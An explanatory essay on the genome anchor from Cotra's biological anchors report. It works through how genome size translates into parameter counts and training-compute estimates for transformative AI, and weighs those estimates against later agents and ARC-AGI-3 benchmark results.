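# The Genome Anchor: Genome Size as an Estimate of the Parameters Needed for Transformative AI

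## What the genome anchor claims, and the terms it uses

The genome anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. Natural selection produced the human brain by searching through genomes, which are short compared with the brains that grow from them, rather than through brains directly. A search for an equally capable AI might therefore need to set only about as many numbers as a genome contains, far fewer than the number of connections in a brain. A search with fewer numbers to set needs fewer examples, and so much less computation.

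The hypothesis comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. The draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents it as one of six ways to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI ("TAI"). Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, that its numbers were "very much in flux".

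The report estimates the year in which an AI developer might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview about the draft (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*), Cotra said this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Older forecasts in the style of Ray Kurzweil estimated the processing power of the human brain and predicted when a computer that powerful would be cheap. Cotra objected that this leaves out most of the computation needed, because someone who owns a computer powerful enough to run a brain still has to find the program that makes it behave like one. The six hypotheses are guesses at how much computation that search takes.

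### Parameters, operations and horizons

Training is a kind of automated trial and error. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a voice recognition model, which takes in an audio file and outputs a guess at the words. The training process compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it does better on similar recordings. Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-2, a text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. Programs that aren't neural networks can also have parameters. The designers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote its function for scoring positions by hand, but left some values for the machine to set by analysing thousands of master games, such as how much a safe king should count against an advantage in space.

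A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A simple feedforward network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each input, so a network with a thousand parameters uses about two thousand FLOP per input. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 1e23 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

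Comparing a model with a brain requires a unit that does not depend on hardware speed. Cotra uses FLOP per subjective second, the number of operations a model performs while processing as much data as a human takes in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words. Epoch AI, a research group that published a summary of the report in 2022, quotes Cotra's example of a hypothetical model that performs a thousand times as many operations per second as the brain but also reads three or four thousand words per second. Its FLOP per subjective second are the same as a human's.

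The hardest term is the effective horizon length: how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. One such stretch of experience is one data point. In the interview with Filan, Cotra ran through several candidates for what a data point could be. A language model predicts a single word and gets feedback at once. A StarCraft model plays for ten minutes and then wins or loses. A student spends an hour on a maths problem before turning to the answer at the back of the book. At the far end, an animal lives for some years and either reproduces or does not, and that whole life is one data point. (The definition is about an amount of data, and the report gives the length in subjective seconds because a subjective second is itself an amount of data.)

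A long horizon is a different problem from noisy feedback. In Cotra's example of making a pot of coffee, if the only reward comes when the coffee is in the cup, the horizon is the whole task, even if the reward is perfectly reliable. Researchers can average out noise by running more attempts in parallel, but to shorten the horizon they have to add intermediate rewards, such as one for reaching the kitchen. The effective horizon can also be much shorter than the task. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of about two minutes, and a match lasts many times longer, but the bot still played at a high level because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network hypotheses, and Karnofsky says the technical reviewers found the report's treatment of task length its most contentious part.

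### The formula

For four of the six hypotheses, including the genome anchor, one formula turns these quantities into a training bill:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P^α data points, where K and α (alpha) are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and from the training of existing models. The formula multiplies operations per subjective second by subjective seconds per data point, then by the number of data points.

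Cotra works through the small example of a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and allows an hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds, per data point. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5e10 data points. (The report shows 1e11 as the parameter count in this calculation, but its answer matches 3e9.) Multiplying the data points by the seconds per data point and the FLOP per second gives about 2e25 FLOP, which costs $200 million at the report's rough price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar.

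The parameter count determines how much training data is needed. With α at 0.8, ten times as many parameters require about 6.3 times as many data points. Cotra's central guess is 3e14 parameters for a network of ordinary design running on the processing power she assumes. Nearly everything the genome anchor adds to the forecast comes from replacing that number with the genome's 7.5e8, which cuts the number of data points by a factor of about 30,000.

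Some later evidence gives decent support for the P^α term in the formula. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses experiments in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Training compute still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent. The multiplier in front varied a lot between environments, which is a reason not to trust any particular value of H or K.

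### The six hypotheses

Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability of being roughly right about the minimum computation needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. The table lists the hypotheses from least to most computation.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Training resembles one brain growing up over about 32 years, with an allowance for cruder engineering | ~1e28 | 5% |
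| Short-horizon neural network | An ordinary network with roughly the brain's processing power gets feedback within seconds or minutes | ~1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A model with roughly the brain's processing power has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and gets feedback after years | ~3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same ordinary network gets feedback after hours or days | ~3e34 | 30% |
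| Long-horizon neural network | The same ordinary network gets feedback after months or years | ~1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | ~1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The lifetime figure was 1e27 until Cotra assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if those amounts were enough, somebody would have built transformative AI already.

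In the interview, Cotra placed the genome anchor conceptually halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers can more or less write down the algorithm by which a baby's brain develops and learns. Under the evolution anchor, they have to redo all of evolution's work to find that algorithm. Under the genome anchor, they search for something the size of a genome, but with the much more efficient methods already used to train neural networks.

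The long wait for feedback comes from the same analogy. Cotra assumes that a transformative model needs some ability that evolution selected for, most likely the ability to learn new skills quickly, and natural selection provided feedback on each genome roughly once a generation. Epoch AI adds that the comparison with evolution doesn't make sense without this long wait, which is why the report has only one genome anchor but three versions of the neural network hypothesis.

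The genome anchor had very little effect on the date the report forecast for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that deleting every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. Cotra's median was around 2050, which by 2026 looked too late. The retrospective attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which the report put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be nearer 200%. The genome anchor is interesting for its underlying claim that genome size is evidence of how much an AI system has to learn.

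### From base pairs to bytes

DNA is a long chain of base pairs, each of which takes one of four values, written G, C, A and T. Two bits can distinguish four values (00, 01, 10, 11), so each base pair holds at most two bits. One complete set of human chromosomes has about 3 billion base pairs, so it holds at most about 6e9 bits, or 7.5e8 bytes (750 megabytes). GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, twice the number of bytes in the genome.

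The report counts one parameter for each byte of the genome, though people often describe the genome anchor in bits. There is no biological reason to prefer bytes. Counting one parameter per bit would multiply P by eight and, with α at 0.8, multiply training compute by about five. That change is small compared with the error Cotra allowed for in the parameter count, roughly three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on either side. She used the full 7.5e8 as her central estimate and left it to a more careful treatment to determine what fraction of the genome is relevant to brain development.

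### Four positions, and the facts that separate them

Cotra's report gives two readings of the anchor. On the architecture reading, researchers build a model with about 7.5e8 parameters that runs on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Each parameter would take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with between one and a hundred in an ordinary network. Cotra was "quite skeptical" that anyone could design such a model quickly. On the long-horizon data reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only limits how many of its training examples need feedback that takes years to arrive. She found this reading more convincing, though still not likely.

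The two rival views reject the step from bytes to parameters. One holds that the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm, the fairly short program that researchers write before training starts. The trained weights correspond to what a brain learns over a lifetime, so the length of the genome doesn't indicate how many weights a model needs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues similarly that a few billion repetitive bits are too few to carry the results of evolution's vast computation, so the lifetime anchor is probably the right one. The other view is that a count of genomic bits measures the wrong thing, and that no conversion rate between base pairs and parameters would fix this.

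Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people can check. If only a small part of the genome concerns the brain, 7.5e8 is too high even on Cotra's own logic. If genome size has no relation to intelligence across species, the raw count is less likely to measure anything relevant to intelligence, which supports the view that it is the wrong thing to count.

The architecture reading also depends on a small code being able to specify a large network that works. Brains suggest that this is possible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the apparent complexity of the brain's wiring exceeds the size of the genome by six orders of magnitude or more, and explains that the genome holds general wiring rules, which are applied during development. It is much less clear whether engineers can find equally good rules for an artificial network.

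The conversion of one byte to one parameter depends on how many bits a trained parameter holds, which researchers have tried to measure. Many language models now have about a billion parameters. They use far less computation per subjective second than the anchor assumes, so they are an imperfect test of it, but they show how much a model can learn with a genome's worth of parameters.

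## Cotra's calculation, from genome size to training compute

The architecture reading requires that researchers be able to build a model as powerful as a brain with only 7.5e8 parameters. The best reason to think they could is that evolution did something similar. Natural selection never set the strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) separately, yet a human genome produces a brain with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Cotra suggests that human researchers "may be able to compete with evolution on this axis".

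They would have good reason to try, because a model with fewer parameters needs fewer data points, and each data point takes years of experience. Some existing designs already do more computation per parameter than a simple network does. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small filter to every part of a picture, so each number in the filter is used in many calculations. Some pure image models use more than 100 FLOP per parameter on each forward pass, in which the network turns one input into one output. Deep Blue had an even higher ratio, because it did a great deal of calculation with comparatively few learned values.

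Researchers also have a more efficient way to search than natural selection. Whether an animal reproduces depends partly on luck, which makes reproduction a noisy test of its genes. Population sizes depend on how many animals an environment can feed, which may be far more than an efficient search needs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method for neural networks, calculates a small change to every parameter that would reduce the error, then makes all the changes at once. If SGD worked on a genome-sized model, the report's median would imply a search through roughly two billion simulated lives. By comparison, for the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 1e21 animals, on average as simple as a nematode worm, were alive at any one time for hundreds of millions of years.

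### Processing power, parameters and horizon

The calculation starts from an estimate of the brain's processing power, which Cotra explained in the interview with Filan. Each synapse does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP when it fires, and it fires about once a second, which comes to roughly 1e15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons adds little to the total unless each neuron does over a thousand times as much as a synapse. Cotra took the estimate from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who looked for hidden computation elsewhere in the brain and found most of the candidates implausible. She acknowledged that many people think the argument is too simple, and allowed a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

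She then raised the figure to 1e16 for a transformative model. Such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten. But the things people build tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, and she estimated that this would raise the figure by a couple of orders of magnitude. For example, eyes have many more megapixels than cameras and are smaller and cheaper to make. The comparison depends on what one measures, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture.

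An error in this estimate affects the genome anchor less than the neural network hypotheses. In an ordinary network, more processing power means more parameters, which need more data, so a tenfold error in F changes the estimated training compute nearly a hundredfold. The genome anchor takes its parameter count from genome size, so the same error changes the estimated training compute only tenfold.

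Cotra gave P, the number of parameters, a range of three orders of magnitude on either side of 7.5e8, from 750,000 to 750 billion. She took the width of this range from her estimate of how much larger or smaller than a brain a transformative model might be, and had no evidence about genomes that supported it. With α at 0.8, the ends of the range correspond to about 1/250 of the central estimate of training compute and 250 times that estimate.

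She gave H, the effective horizon length, a log-uniform distribution from 3e7 subjective seconds (about a year) to 1e9 (about 32 years). "Log-uniform" means that ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely, so a horizon between one and two years is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The median is about 1.7e8 seconds, or five and a half years.

Horizons this long come from the idea that a transformative model needs meta-learning, training that makes a model good at learning. SGD alone learns slowly. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft, while a human professional needs a few years of practice. Cotra doubted that anyone would soon hand-write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, so she expected that SGD would have to find one. The horizons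 are long because it may take years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

The one-year minimum is debatable. Cotra guessed that the average generation lasted several months or years over the part of evolution that selected for learning. A horizon of three months would cut the estimate about twentyfold.

She also sketched two forms such training could take. Copies of a model might compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years, while SGD or an evolutionary method adjusted the model to earn more reward over the whole episode. Or the model might spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person graded the result. In both cases the model would have to run much faster than real time, because otherwise an episode of five subjective years would take five real years.

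### Working the sum

Multiplying H (1.7e8 seconds) by F (1e16 FLOP per second) gives 1.7e24 FLOP per data point. This is close to the 1e24 FLOP that a human brain performs by the age of 32 on Cotra's estimate, because 1.7e8 seconds is about a sixth of 32 years and the model uses ten times the processing power. The other factor is the number of data points, K × P^α, for which the report's figures are not quite consistent.

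The example of the video-game model uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With those values, 7.5e8 parameters need about 2.1e10 data points, or 28 per parameter:

1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1e10 data points

1e16 × 1.7e8 × 2.1e10 ≈ 4e34 FLOP

The report's median is about 3e33, roughly a twelfth of that. One data point per parameter gives about 1.3e33, which is too low to match it. With the central values of F and H, the model would need about 1.7e9 data points to reach 3e33, a little over two per parameter.

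Much of the gap probably comes from K. The quantitative model that Cotra released with the draft uses distributions for the data rule instead of the two fixed numbers in the video-game example. The exponent has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the median estimate is that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1.6e11 data points. Scaling that down to 7.5e8 parameters gives about 5e8 data points and 9e32 FLOP. So the K in the video-game example is about forty times higher than the central value in the full model.

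| Data rule | Data points | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's central values, scaled down from a trillion parameters | 5e8 | 9e32 |
| One data point per parameter | 7.5e8 | 1.3e33 |
| Number implied by the report's median | 1.7e9 | 3e33 |
| K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 | 2.1e10 | 4e34 |

The full model's central values give a result close to the 1e33 that Epoch AI lists as the anchor's median, but only a quarter to a third of the figure in the report itself. The remaining gap is unexplained. The medians of the three neural network hypotheses aren't reproduced either. Setting K to 1,700 gives results above all three, while the full model's central values give results below them. A factor of three is small, though, in a forecast whose overall estimate of training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

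Counting bits instead of bytes also makes little difference on this scale. One parameter per base pair would triple the median, and one per bit would raise it from 3e33 to about 1.6e34.

Researchers have since revised the exponent. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained over 400 language models and found that the amount of training text should double whenever the number of parameters doubles, which makes α equal to 1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, posted the result, and Jacob Hilton replied that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra's report had estimated. The revision matters much less for the genome anchor, because researchers had already trained models with around 7.5e8 parameters, so the formula hardly has to extrapolate.

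The number of data points per parameter matters more. The DeepMind team's results imply about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. That ratio would put the genome anchor at about 2.6e34 FLOP, close to the result with K at 1,700. But the team measured it on text, and nobody knows whether it would hold when each data point is several years of simulated life.

nostalgebraist also noticed an odd feature of the framework. Cotra's estimate of brain processing power fixes the size of the model in advance, so a discovery that makes models more efficient can push the forecast later. The DeepMind result let researchers get better performance from the same compute, but it also meant that a model of any given size should train on more data, which raises the bill for a brain-sized one. The genome anchor shares this feature, since it takes both the model's processing power and its parameter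 count from biology.

### Between a lifetime and a long-horizon network

The median for the genome anchor lies far above the lifetime anchor's 1e28 FLOP and far below the long-horizon network's 1e38.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while growing up, which is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by about three orders of magnitude to allow for cruder engineering, and a further adjustment brought it to 1e28. In the genome anchor, SGD has to find the learning algorithm that a baby gets from its genes, so training requires about two billion data points, each using slightly more than 1e24 FLOP.

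The long-horizon network has to find the same kind of algorithm with the same kind of slow feedback. But it has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome anchor and so needs about 30,000 times as many data points. Dividing 1e38 by 30,000 gives roughly 3e33. (The match is a little too good. The genome anchor's typical horizon is five and a half years and the long-horizon network's is one, which ought to bring the two estimates closer together by a factor of five.)

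The hypothesis with the closest compute estimate is the medium-horizon network, at 3e34 FLOP. Its typical horizon is about nine hours, so each data point takes about 5,500 times less experience than one under the genome anchor, but the network needs 30,000 times as many data points. These two differences nearly cancel. This is part of the reason the genome anchor has so little effect on the forecast. It describes a very different route to transformative AI, but its compute estimate is close to that of the hypothesis Cotra considered most likely.

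### Doubts about a genome-sized architecture

A model with 7.5e8 parameters that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second performs about 13 million FLOP per parameter every second. If it runs ten forward passes a second, fast enough to match a fighter pilot's reactions, it performs more than a million FLOP per parameter on each pass, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network.

Cotra argues that closing this gap would take knowledge that researchers don't have. The designers of an ordinary network don't need to know much about how a brain works, because they can connect a huge number of simple units and let training determine what each one does. To remove nearly all of the parameters while keeping the computation, they would have to decide in advance how the remaining parameters control everything else. Cotra describes this as a big step away from machine learning and towards ordinary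 programming, where a person has to understand the solution before writing it down.

The 3e33 FLOP covers only the search for good parameter values once researchers have such an architecture, not the search for the architecture itself. The anchor allows two to five years for researchers to come up with one. Evolution had far longer to arrive at both the rules by which a genome builds a brain and the particular genome that builds a human one. The analogy with evolution is therefore weaker than it looks, because the architecture reading takes the size of the genome from biology but has to get the rules for using it elsewhere.

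Nobody was building models like this in 2020, which also counts against the architecture reading. A model that could play games, classify images or write text with so few parameters for its processing power, and still learn from a small number of data points per parameter, would have saved its developers a lot of computation. Some developers were instead building models with more parameters for their processing power, such as GShard, a "mixture-of-experts" model that Cotra cites, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each forward pass. She concludes that researchers would need either to learn how the genome codes for the development of the brain and imitate it, or to invent something at least as effective without understanding the biology. The absence of such models is good evidence that the architecture is hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Experiments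 with compact codes for large networks bear more directly on whether one exists.

Even with the right architecture, SGD might not be able to find good parameter values. It relies on small changes to parameters having fairly predictable effects. When one parameter takes part in millions of operations, a small change to it can alter the whole model, and the path from a bad setting to a good one may be much less direct. Training might take much longer to reach the same performance, or researchers might not be able to use gradients at all. Cotra expected any of these problems to make data requirements grow faster with parameter count than they do for ordinary networks.

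This seems the most serious of her objections, because it undermines the calculation as well as the engineering. Cotra estimated K and α partly from the training of ordinary networks. If a compact architecture needs a different search method, we have no reason to expect those constants to apply, and no obvious replacement for them. At worst, the search would be no more efficient than natural selection, and the estimate would rise to the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP, about 30 million times the genome anchor's.

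Cotra had one more piece of evidence against both readings of the anchor, and she considered it substantial. Mice and humans have nearly the same number of base pairs, so a "mouse genome" model would also have 7.5e8 parameters. She supposed that it ran on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and learned to pick up new video games, with one hour-long data point per parameter. Training it would cost about $2.7 million at the report's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. (The report gives $2.25 million, but its inputs multiply to $2.7 million.) Researchers could easily have afforded this, but their various attempts had not produced a model that learned complex new skills in this way.

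The strength of the argument depends on the number of data points. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the mouse-genome model needs 2.1e10 data points and costs about $77 million to train. Cotra used the same constants to estimate that training an ordinary network for the same task would cost $200 million, and said that at that price it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. A cost of $77 million would explain this nearly as well. With the lower data requirement from the full model, the cost falls to about $2 million and her argument works again. The evidence from mice is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of K, and the report uses two very different estimates.

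### Why 10%, and how fast the requirement falls

Most of the 10% probability that Cotra gave the genome anchor seems to come from using genome size to estimate how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon, and very little from the architecture reading. She did not think genome size was clearly better than other ways of making that estimate. She also said that how to divide probability between the hypotheses depends on intuitions that differ from person to person, so the 10% is a judgement, not a calculated result.

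Cotra's adjustment for amounts of compute that companies could already afford removed less than 5% of the genome anchor's probability distribution, compared with about 30% of the lifetime anchor's and about 10% of the short-horizon network's. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 3e33 FLOP would have cost $30 quadrillion in 2020, so the fact that nobody had paid for one is not evidence about whether it would work.

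For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every three years until it had fallen a thousandfold, from 3e33 to about 3e30 FLOP. Her main evidence, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, suggested faster progress. The compute needed to match an older image classifier halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months over 21 years. She assumed a longer halving time because progress on a single benchmark might not carry over to a transformative model, which could need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

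Cheaper hardware lowers the price more than better algorithms do. Epoch AI explains that Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and to level off after falling a millionfold. That alone would bring the price of 3e33 FLOP down to $30 billion. With the thousandfold improvement in algorithms, it would fall to $30 million.

A thousandfold improvement is about ten halvings, which would take thirty years at Cotra's rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that actual algorithmic progress has been nearly 200% a year. At that rate, the improvement would take a little over six years, so the requirement would have reached its supposed floor by about 2026. But that progress came from work on ordinary neural networks, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to a genome-sized architecture, because nobody has built one that could perform transformative tasks.

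## The weaker reading, in which the genome limits only long-horizon training

On the long-horizon data reading, an ordinary network learns mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds, and genome size is used only to estimate how many of its training examples have to last for years. Those examples teach what Cotra called the "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour, which is most likely the ability to learn new skills.

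Natural selection gets feedback about once a generation, and what it accumulates from that feedback has to fit in the genome. An animal learns everything else during its life, from much faster feedback such as a burnt paw or a missed jump. If ordinary training can reproduce this faster learning, then long-horizon training has to supply at most a genome's worth of information.

Cotra illustrates the idea with a simulated body that has many joints and earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps. Coordinating the joints is very complicated, but the body finds out almost at once whether a movement worked. Choosing a direction takes the full 10,000 steps to pay off, but the right answer ("keep going left") takes very few parameters to store and so very few examples to learn. If N examples go towards movement and M towards direction, the average horizon is:

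(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million examples of movement and ten of direction, this comes to about 1.1 steps, although the reward depends on all 10,000.

Cotra was unsure how far the example applies to real training. It is hard to tell what share of a network's capacity goes to each sub-skill, and she wondered whether dividing capacity that way makes sense at all. This is probably the weakest point of the reading, because the genome is a very compact code and an ordinary network might use far more than 7.5e8 parameters to store the same ability. It would then presumably need more long examples too.

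### Adding up the two kinds of training

Take Cotra's central network, with 3e14 parameters and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 6.5e14 data points. Suppose that each of these lasts one second, and add one example of 5.5 subjective years (1.7e8 seconds) for each byte of the genome:

Quick feedback: 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14 ≈ 6.5e30 FLOP

Slow feedback: 1e16 × 1.7e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1.3e33 FLOP

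Long-horizon training takes about 200 times as much compute as short-horizon training, even though it uses fewer than one in 800,000 of the examples. Those long-horizon examples add up to about four billion years of simulated experience.

The total compute is almost the same as for the architecture reading with one data point per parameter. Both readings require the same number of years-long examples and the same compute per example, and the short-horizon training of the huge network adds only half a percent. The choice between them therefore hardly affects the compute forecast, though it matters a great deal for engineering.

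The sum does depend on the assumption that everything outside the hard core has a horizon of about a second. If the other data points averaged more than about three minutes, they would cost more than the slow part. At an hour each they would cost 2.3e34 FLOP, and the size of the genome would barely affect the total. (With the lower data requirement from Cotra's full model, the two parts cost the same when the other data points average a little over two hours.)

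### How much training needs a long horizon

The genome implies far fewer long examples than the other guesses in Cotra's report. She considered that 1% or 10% of the training data might have to focus on long-horizon behaviour. For the network above, 1% would be 6.5e12 examples, which at 5.5 years each would take about 1e37 FLOP. Using the genome's 7.5e8 examples instead reduces that compute by a factor of nearly 9,000.

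She also sketched a model in which skills transfer partly from short timescales to longer ones. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon falls from 4.4 years when q is 0.2 to 15 minutes when q is 0.8. The mixture in the worked example is more optimistic than either, with an average of just over three minutes.

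The most optimistic people expect that learning to predict what comes next will account for nearly all of the training compute, because a model that predicts well builds up concepts it can reuse almost everywhere. The hard core would then be much smaller than a genome. In the worked example, the slow part would take only as much compute as the quick part if it needed about four million long examples instead of 750 million.

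Cotra lists several ways developers might achieve this. A person who knows which habits have long-term benefits can reward them immediately, as parents do with tooth-brushing. A long chain of reasoning can consist of short steps that a model learns separately. Some skills may extend to longer tasks without further training. For example, a network that has learned arithmetic on numbers of many lengths may have learned the underlying rules, which also work on longer numbers. If the model acts only at the start of an episode, the developer can simulate the consequences using much less compute than the model needs to run.

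Cotra initially leaned towards the view that long-horizon training would account for most of the training compute, but ended her investigation very uncertain. She thought that different intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to. The genome has the advantage of providing a number, where most of them had only an intuition.

### Rechecking the test from mice and video games

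Nobody had trained a $2 million mouse-genome model to learn new video games, even though an ordinary network for the same task would have cost $200 million. Cotra counted this against the hypothesis. The test applies to the long-horizon data reading as much as to the architecture reading, because the quick training of a network that small would add at most about $65,000 to the cost.

But the two estimates use different rules for the amount of training data, with one example per parameter for the mouse-genome model and about 22 for the ordinary network. The table applies each rule to both models.

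| Data rule | Mouse-genome model (7.5e8 parameters) | Ordinary network (3e9 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's central values | $1.8 million | $5.5 million |
| One data point per parameter | $2.7 million | $11 million |
| K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 | $77 million | $234 million |

The hundredfold gap has shrunk to a factor of three or four. It can't be much larger under any single rule, because the ordinary network has only four times as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes. Cotra therefore tested the genome anchor at a size where it predicts nearly the same thing as the alternatives. For a network on the scale of the human brain, the parameter counts differ by a factor of 400,000.

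This leaves very little of the argument. High data requirements would explain why neither the mouse-genome model nor the ordinary network existed in 2020. If the requirements are low, both were cheap enough that their absence is hard to explain, which counts against the neural network hypotheses almost as much as against the genome anchor. At most, the test was a reason to doubt the whole framework or to suspect that something other than money was holding researchers back.

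### Agents that learn new games

Results from a DeepMind agent suggest that it was something other than money. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a network called AdA, trained to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one task, AdA has to end up holding a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. It must discover which two objects create the cube when brought together, and bringing the wrong two together destroys them. AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement comes from its memory of earlier attempts.

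The team compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks that were not in the training set. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. The players had first practised on 23 other tasks, so they too had prior experience.

AdA has 353 million parameters, less than half the number of bytes in the genome and about an eighth of the minimum Cotra guessed for learning new games. It trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week to train a smaller network that AdA learned from at the start.

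These figures also allow a rough check on the data rules. Training episodes had between one and six attempts. If the average episode lasted a minute and a half, AdA trained on about 150 million of them, or 0.4 per parameter. The rule with K at 1,700 gives about 12 billion data points for a network of this size, roughly eighty times as many as AdA trained on. Cotra's full model gives about 280 million, which is much closer. The comparison is loose, since AdA was still improving when training stopped and its effective horizon may have been shorter than an episode. But it favours the lower-cost rows of the table, where a learner of new games was affordable in 2020 on either hypothesis.

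Researchers in 2020 seem to have lacked the method. Bauer and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network, an older design with a simpler kind of memory, could not adapt to these tasks at all. Choosing training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than choosing them at random. Without the coaching, a large version did worse than one less than a tenth of its size. So a model can be affordable for years before anyone knows how to train it, and its absence is weak evidence of how many parameters or examples it needs.

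AdA is still a narrow learner. All of its tasks come from one world with a handful of object types, and the agent receives a description of the goal. People could solve a task that required using one object to push another, but AdA couldn't, because such situations were rare in training. A mouse-like learner would have to handle games much less like the ones it was trained on.

General-purpose models have since achieved much of that. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on first encountering a game with a human baseline (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores only 25% for it.

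The best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with software that preserved its reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%.

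Some of this improvement involved no new training. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game, and plan with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games with its parameters unchanged. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) got a smaller gain from the same model by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when the history grew too long.

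The format of the games may have hidden some ability as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment, separate from its benchmark, with five games that imitate the logic of *ARC-AGI-3* games in short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level on these games and people needed 47, though the medians were almost equal. All of this is another reason to distrust an argument from absence. A model can have most of what it takes to learn a new game and still score close to zero because of how people run it or present the game.

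So Cotra's objection no longer holds, but the newer models also weaken the case for a genome-sized hard core. She expected years-long training examples because she thought efficient learning might be impossible to train without them. No developer could have supplied 7.5e8 examples of that length. Training on them would take 1.3e30 FLOP, or $13 trillion at the report's 2020 price, even for a model with a thousandth of the processing power she assumed. The models learned to learn new games without such examples, roughly as people who expected short-horizon training to dominate had predicted.

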